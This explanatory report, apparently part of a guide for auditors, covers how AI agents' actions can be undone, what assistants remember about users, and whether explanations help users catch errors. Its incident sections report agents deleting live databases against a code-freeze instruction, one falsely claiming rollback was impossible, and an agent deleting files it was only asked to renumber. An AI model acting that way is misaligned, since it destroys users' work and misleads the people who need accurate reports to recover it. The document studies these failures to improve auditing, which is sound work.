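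Saving a file before an agent changes it can make an approval prompt unnecessary, but how many prompts this removes depends on the work. A system described below more than halved them on simple file tasks, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026) found almost no saving in the 1,209 recorded agent runs they studied in *Can You Undo It?*. A cautious rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times in those runs. Letting the agent go ahead wherever software could have saved a private file beforehand would have removed only one of those prompts, because only one file change qualified.

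### What an exact undo requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Taken strictly, the third requirement rules out every booking, since the hotel receives the new dates. For the trip it is more useful to ask whether the hotel has acted on them, for instance by selling the old nights to someone else. The five actions then look like this:

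| Action | Reversible | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the old flight | Until the airline resells the seat, if it reinstates bookings at all | Compensable: the user can buy another seat at the current fare |
| Booked the new flight | Until free cancellation ends at midnight | Compensable, for a fee |
| Changed the hotel dates | While the old nights are free at the old price | Compensable: another room or a higher price |
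| Emailed the client | Only before the message leaves | Compensable if a correction is enough, otherwise irreversible |
| Stored the morning preference | Until the assistant uses it, if deletion really works | Compensable: the user can change any booking it influenced |

Every class in the table changes with time, so a product that labels an action "reversible" should also give the deadline for reversing it. Waghmare and Sufi add a class for recovery that needs a person or an outside process. For example, a user may be unable to restore the old ticket through the product but able to have the airline's staff reinstate it after an hour on the phone.

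The labels are open to dispute. Waghmare and Sufi published draft labels for 536 tools that agents can use. In the draft, 115 of the 203 tools that change something are labeled irreversible and 31 exactly restorable. Sufi then rated 148 of the 536 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context and the changes the agent has made to the outside world. Software can always restore an earlier context by deleting the end of the conversation, but the outside world can be only partly restored. For example, if a user rewinds the chat to a point before the assistant emailed a client, the email is removed from the assistant's context, but the client still knows about it.

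### Four ways to undo

With snapshots, the software copies the affected files or records before the agent acts, and puts the copy back if the user asks. A checkpoint is a point in the session that the user can return to in this way. Checkpoints cannot restore anything the software didn't copy, and they can erase later work. If a colleague edits a file after the agent does, and the user wants to undo only the agent's change, restoring the snapshot removes the colleague's edit too.

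Waghmare and Sufi used small text files to test what happens when an agent's change is undone after a colleague has made a later edit. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all eight trials. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the colleague's work in the four trials where the two had edited different paragraphs. In the other four, where they had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. With Git, the standard version-control program, a command meant to undo the agent's latest commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

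With staging, the software writes the agent's changes to a holding area and shows the agent the files as if the originals had been changed. The user then reviews the changes and applies or discards them. The originals change only if the user applies them. Staging works for files, but staging a booking doesn't hold the airline fare, which may lapse while the user decides.

A product can **delay** a command so that the user can cancel it before it takes effect. An email program might hold a message for 30 seconds, and a hosting company might keep a deleted database for two days. A delay suits deletions, because few people need a deletion to take effect at once. It can't help a user who notices a mistake too late. If the recipient has already read an email or copied an attachment, deleting the message doesn't undo that.

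Database researchers developed sagas for long jobs that a system cannot simply roll back. Each step in a saga has a compensating step. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps for everything it has completed, starting with the most recent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) combines sagas with snapshots, so that the agent returns to a checkpoint and the software compensates for the steps that have already taken effect.

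Undoing the trip's steps in reverse order is risky because the assistant would cancel the new flight before looking for a seat on 10 March, which might leave the user with no flight. The seat could also cost far more than it did originally, and the user may then prefer to keep the new date. An undo that spends money therefore needs its own preview and approval prompt.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that provides such a preview for agents that operate ordinary applications. Before a rollback, TaskVM lists the steps it would restore and marks those it can't compensate for automatically. In automated tests, it restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two comparison agents on the same model had no restore function and failed all eight of their trials. In a separate study, 37 people reported more control over recovery and more trust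 with TaskVM than with a chat interface. The researchers had replayed the same outcomes in both, so these ratings don't show that recovery works.

Whichever mechanism a product uses, its wording can mislead users. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that developers should describe what an undo will achieve, not just which command it reverses. Reverting a file does not retract a release that other people have copied, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that the tool has already passed on. If the product has emailed a client, the button should read "Send a correction (the client may have read the first message)" instead of "Undo email". Where repair is impossible, Shi and DiFranzo want the product to tell the user so and to check more carefully before it acts.

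Published descriptions seldom go into this much detail. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 40 clearly described the agent's tools but only two clearly described recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 and a way to undo effects outside the agent in even fewer. Some of the systems may have recovery functions that their makers did not write about.

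### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Actions should be easiest to undo when an agent works on the user's own computer, because software can copy nearly everything the agent touches. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* studies what happens without such protection, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about 13 coding products. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses not shown to cause harm.

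Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwritten files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a permanent loss than about a file they quickly restored, so the share of permanent losses in everyday use is probably lower.

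Most reports had more than one cause:

| Source of the problem | Reports, out of 290 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | The user asked it to archive files and it deleted them |
| The surrounding software | 218 | It blocked one way of deleting a file and left others open |
| The user's review | 105 | The user had switched approval prompts off |

In 80 of the 105 reports involving user review, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not show what the command would do. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever the script contains. Better models would not remove all of these causes. In 28 reports, the user's instruction had dropped out of the agent's context during a long session, so the model no longer had access to it.

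The researchers then built YoloFS, a Linux file system that stages every change the agent makes and takes a snapshot after each command. It also gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, and go forward again if going back was a mistake, but only the user can apply the changes to the real files. Since nobody can undo the reading of a password, YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places.

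YoloFS was tested on 11 routine-looking commands that secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, Claude Code took the changes to be intended, but the original files remained safe until the user accepted the changes. On 112 ordinary file tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4, the same average as Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox first. The success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it.

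These results are good evidence that an agent can repair its own mistakes if the software shows it what changed. But the test projects were tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, and no person reviewed the staged changes. The tests also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. In one of the three uncorrected tasks, Claude Code noted that a script had deleted the source folder but treated this as normal for a deployment. A hurried user might well agree, so the final review still has some of the weaknesses of an approval prompt, even though it comes only once and shows real changes.

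### What current checkpoints leave out

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, and users can rewind the files, the conversation or both. In its documentation, Anthropic lists what rewinding does not restore:

- files that a shell command changed
- most edits by helper agents
- most changes that the user or another session made
- files that the project reaches through certain kinds of link
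- files whose snapshots have expired, by default about 30 days after the session last saved one

The first exclusion matters most, because agents use shell commands for whatever their built-in tools can't do. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same gap in another coding agent and gives file deletion as an example. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control as well. When a rewind skips linked files, Claude Code warns the user and reports how many it skipped. Auditors should check whether a similar warning appears after a shell command deletes something.

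In office work, users may need another company's product to undo an AI product's mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026) reports that William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox, but might have lost them if he had kept them only on a laptop.

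Unsaved text in a browser is even less safe. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened tabs containing half-written drafts. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text from an editor with formatting, the kind that many web-based office tools use.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin of the software community SaaStr, despite instructions to change nothing during a code freeze. It also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the rollback function worked, but the agent's false statement delayed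 its use.

Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had promised better rollback and automatic separation of test data from live data. According to Replit's current *Data recovery* page, users can restore the test database from checkpoints and return the live database to an earlier point in time, up to seven days back on the Core plan.

In the second case, whether the user could undo a deletion depended on how the agent gave the command. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry records that the agent also deleted the backups attached to the same storage volume. Railway, the hosting company, explained that a customer who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through its programming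 interface took effect at once. The agent had used the programming interface. Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

That rescue covered only some ways of losing a database. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked Railway's forum for the same help after erasing data inside a database rather than deleting the volume that held it. The consequence for the customer was much the same, but someone replied that Railway keeps a snapshot in case a user deletes a volume, and that this was a very different situation.

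### How to test undo

The test compares three states: before the agent acts, after it acts and after the undo.

1. The auditors record everything the product can change, using the files and the airline's, hotel's and email provider's own records.
2. They let the product carry out a task with a planted error, so that there is something worth undoing.
3. They wait. In some runs they also have a second person edit one of the same files.
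4. They trigger the undo as a user would, with the button or by asking for it.
5. They record everything again. The agent's changes should be gone, and the second person's work should still be there.

What happened at PocketOS is a reason to repeat the test for each way to get the same result, such as deleting data through a menu, a shell command or a programming interface. Auditors should also test whether undo works after they close the session.

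In an invented example, the travel assistant moves the wrong trip. The user still has to see the client on 10 March. The assistant has made 12 changes, and the user presses undo 45 minutes later.

| Change | Number | After the undo |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries moved | 4 | Restored |
| Itinerary and expense files edited | 2 | Restored |
| New flight booked | 1 | Cancelled, with a full refund |
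| Hotel dates changed | 1 | Restored at the old price |
| Morning preference stored | 1 | Removed |
| Browser tab closed on a half-written note | 1 | Note lost |
| Client told about the new date | 1 | Email still in the client's inbox |
| Old flight cancelled | 1 | Seat resold; the cheapest alternative costs $390 |

The undo restored nine of the 12 changes, or 75%, but the user still cannot reach the meeting without buying another ticket. Reporting only the percentage would make this look like a fairly good result, so auditors should also name the worst remaining consequence and give its cost.

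**Time.** Let *w* be the time during which a change remains reversible. An undo can succeed only if

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>restore</sub> ≤ *w*.

Suppose the airline resold the seat after ten minutes and the undo took five. The user needed to notice the cancellation within five minutes but took 45. Even an instant undo would have come too late, but an immediate message might have saved the seat. Auditors can measure the time to notice in a user experiment. They should measure the time to restore until the outside records are correct, even if the product displays "Done" earlier.

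**Truthfulness.** Before and after the undo, the auditors ask the product what it can recover and compare its answers with the records. If it wrongly says everything is back to normal, the user may not discover the missing flight until the day of the trip. If it wrongly says recovery is impossible, as Replit's agent did, the user may give up on data that still exists. An accurate message would be: "I reversed nine changes. Your 10 March seat is gone, and the cheapest replacement is $390. The client still has my email, and I have not sent a correction. I could not recover the note you were writing."

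## Can users see, correct and delete what the product remembers?

Users of the main AI assistants can view and edit some of what the assistants remember about them, but rarely all of it. When researchers tested five assistants in June and July 2026, the memory pages showed less than half of the personal details the assistants had kept. Deleting a detail can also take several steps, because a product may hold it in a saved note, an old chat and a connected email account.

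### How a stored preference shapes a later booking

The travel assistant stored a note that the user prefers morning departures. It could have arrived at the same preference in other ways, and the user would have to delete something different in each case.

| Kind of memory | How the assistant comes to favour mornings | What the user must delete |
|---|---|---|
| Saved entry | It wrote "prefers morning departures" after one early booking | The entry |
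| Recall from chat history | It finds an old chat about a 7 a.m. flight | The chat |
| Inferred trait | It has combined several chats into a profile of an "early riser" | The trait, and the chats that could produce it again |
| Connected files and apps | It reads an old boarding pass in the user's email | The email, or the assistant's access to it |

Products often combine these. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

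Memory can affect a task before the user sees any results. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT uses a remembered location or diet to refine a restaurant search. Suppose that a month after the trip, the user asks the travel assistant for a cheap flight to Denver, and it uses a remembered preference to search only for morning flights. It offers three, the cheapest at $310. The user picks that one, unaware of a $190 flight at 2 p.m. The approval prompt gives the correct time and price for the chosen flight, so reading it carefully would not reveal the cheaper one.

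An auditor therefore needs to find out:

- what the product stores, including its own inferences
- how much of that it shows the user
- which stored information it used for a particular answer
- what a deletion removes, and how soon.

### What ChatGPT decided to remember

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data from 80 ChatGPT users, who requested copies under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and donated them for research. The data included 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. ChatGPT had started the other 96% itself. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that users phrased differently, but ChatGPT would still have started most of the entries unless they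 missed hundreds.

About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health. GPT-4o labelled the entries and matched human labels only 74% of the time, so these shares are approximate. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated policy that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks.

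GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. Others were guesses. For example, when one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The note about morning departures is a similar guess, and it does harm only when the assistant uses it to narrow a search.

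These entries came from ChatGPT's list of saved memories. OpenAI now calls that list the legacy version and offers a broader summary that ChatGPT continually updates. Users may find it harder to spot a single bad guess in a summary than in a list.

### Stored and visible memory in five assistants

Dash and colleagues could study only what ChatGPT had recorded in its memory log. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) looked for information that products keep but don't show. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes in 11 categories, including a home address, a medical history and a favourite food. They chose plausible but rare values, such as an unusual chronic illness in a young adult. If an assistant later named that illness, it had almost certainly learned it from the account rather than its general training.

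They then opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, and used a program to run about 3,800 sessions. In one set of accounts, the invented users mentioned their details in passing during ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other set, they pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this".

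The researchers tested each account in three memory settings: with all memory on, with the chat history deleted but longer-lasting memory kept, and with both deleted. In the second setting, they looked for each attribute on the memory page, asked a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute separately. They counted an attribute as stored if any of these checks revealed it. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and its marks matched human marks on 99% of a sample of 500.

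After the ordinary conversations, the checks revealed these numbers of attributes, out of 83. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and Replika's total is calculated from the average for all five products.

| Product | Memory page | General question | Separate questions | Stored (any check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
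| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |

In the study by Jarin and colleagues, the five memory pages together showed 86 of the 203 attributes that the assistants had stored, or 42%, and left out 58%. The paper reports that users can see around 20% less than the assistants store, but that figure is the average gap between what the separate questions revealed and what the memory page showed (21 percentage points, calculated over all 83 attributes). Claude's gap was zero by that measure because its page and the separate questions each revealed 21 attributes, but its page still lacked five of the 26 attributes Claude had stored.

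Pasted text with memory cues raised the average share of attributes stored from 49% to 58%. Copilot changed most, storing 54 attributes instead of 33. Its memory page also showed 33 attributes instead of none, which suggests that the page mainly lists things that look like explicit requests to remember. A user who never says "remember" might see an empty page and conclude that Copilot has stored nothing.

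Some of the hidden details may have come from the deleted chats rather than a separate hidden store. The difference matters to engineers but little to users, since the assistant could still use the information. Asking the assistant about a detail also doesn't reliably show whether it has that information. In one test, Copilot denied having a persona's birth date and then disclosed it in reply to a different prompt.

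### What remained after deletion

In the third setting, the researchers deleted both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each attribute again. The table shows how often the assistants answered correctly before and after the memories were deleted, with the chats absent in both cases. Replika's "before" figures are again calculated from the averages.

| Product | Ordinary conversations, before → after | Pasted text with memory cues, before → after |
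|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% → 27% | 46% → 28% |
| Gemini | 10% → 0% | 21% → 8% |
| Copilot | 25% → 24% | 33% → 2% |
| Claude | 10% → 1% | 19% → 5% |
| Replika | 26% → 13% | 21% → 18% |

The strangest results came from Copilot, where deletion removed nearly everything it had learned from text with memory cues but almost nothing it had picked up in ordinary conversation. The researchers do not explain the difference. Perhaps the delete button cleared saved entries but not details that Copilot stored in another form.

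ChatGPT still revealed that one persona had ulcerative colitis and that a work visa had come through, details it is very unlikely to have guessed. It could more plausibly have guessed attributes with few possible values, such as gender or relationship status. Some deletions may also have been slow rather than incomplete. OpenAI warns that memory changes can take time to spread through its systems. When a user turns off the use of chat history, the company schedules what ChatGPT learned from old chats for deletion within 30 days. Gemini's figures don't test the option that Google documented for deleting memories, because the researchers could not find it and deleted only the chats.

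Information can also leave the product before the user deletes it. In these tests, Gemini was the only one of the five that would send an email on its own, so Jarin and colleagues tried to make it include remembered details that nobody had mentioned in the current session. It did so in 31.9% of attempts. Of the 83 attributes, 59 (71%) reached the recipient at least once, including a home address and a history of heavy drinking. The prompts were designed to extract such details, so ordinary emails would probably contain far fewer. But the travel assistant could cause the same harm with one sentence telling the client that the trip had moved because of a hospital appointment.

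### What the companies tell users

The companies' help pages confirm that deletion often takes more than one step. The table draws on OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the privacy information that Google (2026) updated in October, and Microsoft's page on the personal version of Copilot.

| Product | How users view and correct memory | What a deletion can leave behind |
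|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | They edit a summary that may omit details, or a list of saved memories | Deleting a chat may leave a saved memory of it, and files and connected apps need separate attention |
| Claude | They edit a list of topics, which Anthropic describes as complete | Deleting a chat leaves the memories that came from it |
| Gemini | Eligible users edit a summary | Disconnecting an app leaves its information in past chats |
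| Copilot | They ask "What do you know about me?" and tell Copilot what to remember or forget | Deleting all memory leaves the conversations |

An audit should also test whether controls do what their labels suggest. ChatGPT users can select "Don't mention this again" for something in the summary, which makes ChatGPT refer to it less but does not delete the source. Someone who chose the same option for the morning preference might reasonably expect the travel assistant to stop filtering flights by it. If the assistant stopped mentioning the preference but kept applying it, the user would be worse off than before, because they would lose their only clue that it was still in use.

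Microsoft advises Copilot users to check that a deletion worked by asking "What do you know about me?" again. In the *FORGETMENOT* tests, a general question like this revealed only 15 of the 33 attributes that Copilot had stored, so a user can't be confident that a detail is gone just because the answer leaves it out.

Google tells Gemini users who want to remove information that came from a connected app to disconnect the app and delete every chat containing the information. If they do only one, Gemini may still find the information in a past chat or in the app. Deleting the original email or photo may take days to affect Gemini.

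Claude's memory changed during the summer. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports that Anthropic added a setting for sensitive subjects soon after giving users the view by topic. The *FORGETMENOT* results may describe an older design, in which deleting a conversation also removed it from Claude's memory. Deleting a conversation no longer does this. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, so a user who deletes a topic must also delete the chat behind it to keep Claude from finding it.

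An employer's administrators can search for and delete what Microsoft 365 Copilot remembers about staff. Copilot keeps these memories in a hidden folder of each person's mailbox. But Microsoft states that memory actions create no entries in its audit log. If Copilot gave a customer the wrong delivery address because of an outdated memory, an investigator could not use that log to find out when the memory appeared or who changed it.

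### Memory claims that users cannot check

Assistants also make claims about their own memory, such as "I've learned how you like to travel." The model generates these claims, as it does reports of its actions, so they also need to be checked against records. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) did this for Lita, a companion agent they ran on Slack for about a month with nine colleagues. They compared Lita's statements about itself with users' ratings, the log of what it had written to memory, and its source code, then classified the claims as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

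Lita kept all 253 facts that it stored about users. It also recorded observations about each person's habits, and was supposed to match new observations with old ones and become more confident in those that recurred. It never found a match, because the software looked for shared words by splitting sentences at spaces, and Japanese is written without them. Lita discarded 296 of its 402 observations. It kept only 12 of 61 for the person who talked to it most, compared with 10 of 15 for the person who talked to it least.

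The users had no way of noticing this. On average they rated Lita's recall of past conversations at 67% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%, although only the memory behind the first worked. The second rating may have been partly deserved, since Lita still used the observations it had kept, so Ikeda and Ishikawa left that claim unresolved.

They argue that users can check a claim only when they have the evidence for it. Anyone could read the transcripts and confirm that Lita was unusually interested in sounds, since it used words for them about five times as often as the users did. Users are also the best judges of whether they felt understood, but they cannot check a claim about what happens inside the software. A traveller can confirm that the assistant remembered a favourite hotel, but not that it has "learned from every trip", because they never see which trips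 it has forgotten.

Participants could ask Lita to list what it had stored about them, but the fault still went unnoticed because the list left out what the software had discarded. The researchers want products to report how many observations they write, merge and discard. Their study was small, and the anonymous ratings could not be matched to individual logs, so the study shows how such a failure can stay hidden but not how common it is.

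### Test accounts with distinctive facts

Auditors can use the *FORGETMENOT* method on a smaller scale. They open an account for an invented traveller and supply unlikely facts, such as a collection of antique barometers or a need to land before the 11:40 ferry. Each fact should enter by only one route, so that auditors can trace it if the assistant mentions it later. The routes are a passing mention in a chat, an explicit request, an uploaded file and a connected email account. Auditors also need a second account that never receives these facts, which *FORGETMENOT* lacked, to measure how often the assistant gets such facts right by chance.

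In a new session, the auditors read the memory page, ask a general question and then ask about each fact. To find out whether a memory affects the assistant's choices, they need two accounts that differ only in that memory. The effect of the note about mornings is

*E* = *P*(morning flight | note) − *P*(morning flight | no note).

Suppose the auditors ask each account for a flight 20 times. The assistant offers a morning flight 18 times with the note and 8 times without it, so *E* is 50 percentage points. If it mentions the note in only 3 of the 20 runs with the note, it is mostly applying the preference without telling the user. The auditors then change the note to "prefers afternoon departures" and repeat the requests, because an edit may change the memory page without changing the flight search.

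To test deletion, auditors remove one source at a time and test again immediately, after two days, and after the longest delay the vendor mentions. One test can spoil the next, because once the assistant has answered a question about the barometers, its answer is in the chat history, and the assistant may find the fact there next time. Auditors can avoid this by preparing several identical accounts and using each one once. In ChatGPT, they can also use a temporary chat, which can read existing memories without adding to them.

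### Is a visible list enough?

Companies have a good case for letting assistants remember things automatically. Without memory, a traveller who uses a wheelchair would have to explain this before every booking. Anthropic promises "less re-explaining and more picking up where you left off" in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Google switched on Gemini's use of past chats by default, saying that this makes responses more relevant and that users can turn it off. The technology is also improving. According to OpenAI figures cited in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

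Asking permission for every memory would also add to the approval prompts that people already click through. In the study by Dash and colleagues, the 65 users with memory entries had about 32 each. Anthropic's current design for Claude is a reasonable compromise. Claude saves everyday facts without asking, but stores sensitive subjects such as health only if the user turns that setting on. It then shows a notice each time it saves a sensitive fact. It never stores some things, including government ID numbers and immigration status. This design protects privacy better than it protects the user's money, because a preference that isn't sensitive, such as one for morning flights, can still cost the user $120.

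Users need a list of memories because they can't correct an entry they can't find. Feng and colleagues propose a law requiring editable memory, which would at least guarantee such a list. But even with a complete list, few people will remember to check it before a task like booking a flight and work out which of perhaps a hundred entries will affect that task.

Showing a memory when it affects a result would help users more. The travel assistant could write, "I searched only for morning flights because you took one in March", with buttons to search all times or forget the preference. Some products already do part of this. ChatGPT may list the sources behind a personalised answer, and Claude links to the past chats it refers to. Auditors should test these features before treating them as complete. OpenAI acknowledges that its list may not show every factor, and Google promises only that Gemini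 "will try" to identify what it used from connected apps. With a pair of test accounts, auditors can count how often a memory changes the result and the product fails to mention it.

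## How much explanation helps users catch errors?

An explanation helps users catch an error when it gives them something to compare with what they already know. Longer explanations do not reliably help. In recent studies, fuller or better-organised explanations often made people faster, more satisfied or more confident, but did little to help them spot wrong results.

### Five levels of explanation

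Suppose the travel assistant books a flight that lands in the client's city at 9:40. It took the meeting time, 11:00, from an old email. The client has since moved the meeting to 9:00, and the user knows this. The assistant could explain its choice at five levels.

| What the explanation covers | Example | Would the user catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant did | "I booked the flight that lands at 9:40." | Only by thinking of the meeting unprompted |
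| Why | "It was the cheapest flight that arrives before your meeting." | Probably not |
| On what evidence | "The client's email of 2 March gives the time as 11:00." | Yes, if they read it |
| What it assumed | "I assumed that the meeting is still at 11:00." | Yes, if they read it |
| What would have changed the choice | "For a meeting before 10:30, I would have booked the 7:50 arrival for $60 more." | Yes, and they learn of a better flight |

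The stated reason is the most reassuring of the five and the least useful here. It suggests that the assistant has already compared the flight with the meeting, so the user has less cause to compare them.

### More detail or less?

Some people want products to show more because users can't check what they can't see. Closing messages already leave out most of what agents do, and a shorter account would leave out the old email too. Others want products to show less because, they argue, nobody reads a long account. Shome and colleagues found that Manus's running commentary went by too fast for the first-time users they watched.

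Users say they want different things for different tasks. For *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Liang, Barik and colleagues reviewed 11 agents and drew up a list of design questions, which they refined in interviews with eight practitioners. They then had 20 people rent a holiday home or shop online using a simulated agent that a researcher operated from another room. In some tasks the agent got stuck, chose the wrong option, spent money or contacted someone. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the participants' views in detail.

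When little was at stake, many participants wanted to do something else while the agent worked and read a short summary at the end. When the agent was about to spend money or contact a person, they wanted to know what it was doing as it happened. Apart from the stakes, people were happier to delegate on websites they knew well. One participant would want to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, even though a mistake would do little harm.

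Participants also wanted the agent to explain its reasoning only where it had a real choice. One did not want messages such as "there's only one button and I'm clicking on it". Another suggested showing very little at first and letting users open the details.

These preferences came from employees of one large technology company who had all come across agents before, and the study did not measure whether any level of detail helped them catch errors. Hiding details behind a click also has a weakness, because a traveller who reads "Flight booked, arriving 9:40" has no reason to open them. A product that shows few details at first should therefore include its riskiest assumptions among them.

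### Three studies of one agent's trace

The most detailed evidence on traces comes from three studies of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that shows users an editable plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how people check the prototype's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, so the total was 28 different people.

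The first study used the standard trace, which lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once. In one, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

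Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some had doubts but didn't follow up on them. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked participants to judge finished work. The full trace remained available.

| Display | What it emphasised | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time |
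|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The order of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | A written justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

Each display was tested with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment. The participants' comments are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong result, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else. The specification listed assumptions, which participants praised and sometimes used to find errors. But several felt lost without the sequence of steps, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

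The final design therefore linked the checklist and assumptions to the relevant lines and screenshots in the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight results produced with GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced. They saw four in the standard display and four in the new one, and half of the results in each display were wrong.

| Measure | Standard | New | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
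| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when users caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7) when users accepted a wrong result | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that readers can compare effects on time, accuracy and confidence. If *M* is an average, *s* is the standard deviation and *ν* is the number of degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size, then

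*g* ≈ [1 − 3/(4*ν* − 1)] × (*M*<sub>new</sub> − *M*<sub>standard</sub>) / *s*.

The term in square brackets corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For confidence, the averages differ by 1.18 points and the standard deviation is about 1.34. The ratio is 0.88, which the correction lowers to 0.85. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

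A study of twelve people can settle very little. The interval for accuracy includes both a medium-sized harm and a large benefit. The interval for speed includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. To detect an effect of 0.2 reliably, the researchers would have needed roughly 200 people to try both displays.

The new display may have saved time, but the published averages imply that it didn't help participants in this sample catch more errors. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with both the standard display and the new one. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer objections to correct results.

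The researchers suspect that the checklist itself raised confidence. It put a green tick beside any requirement that the agent's trace recorded as met, even if the record was false. The travel assistant would get a tick for "arrives before the meeting". Many participants also did the tasks themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

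### When explanations reduce overreliance

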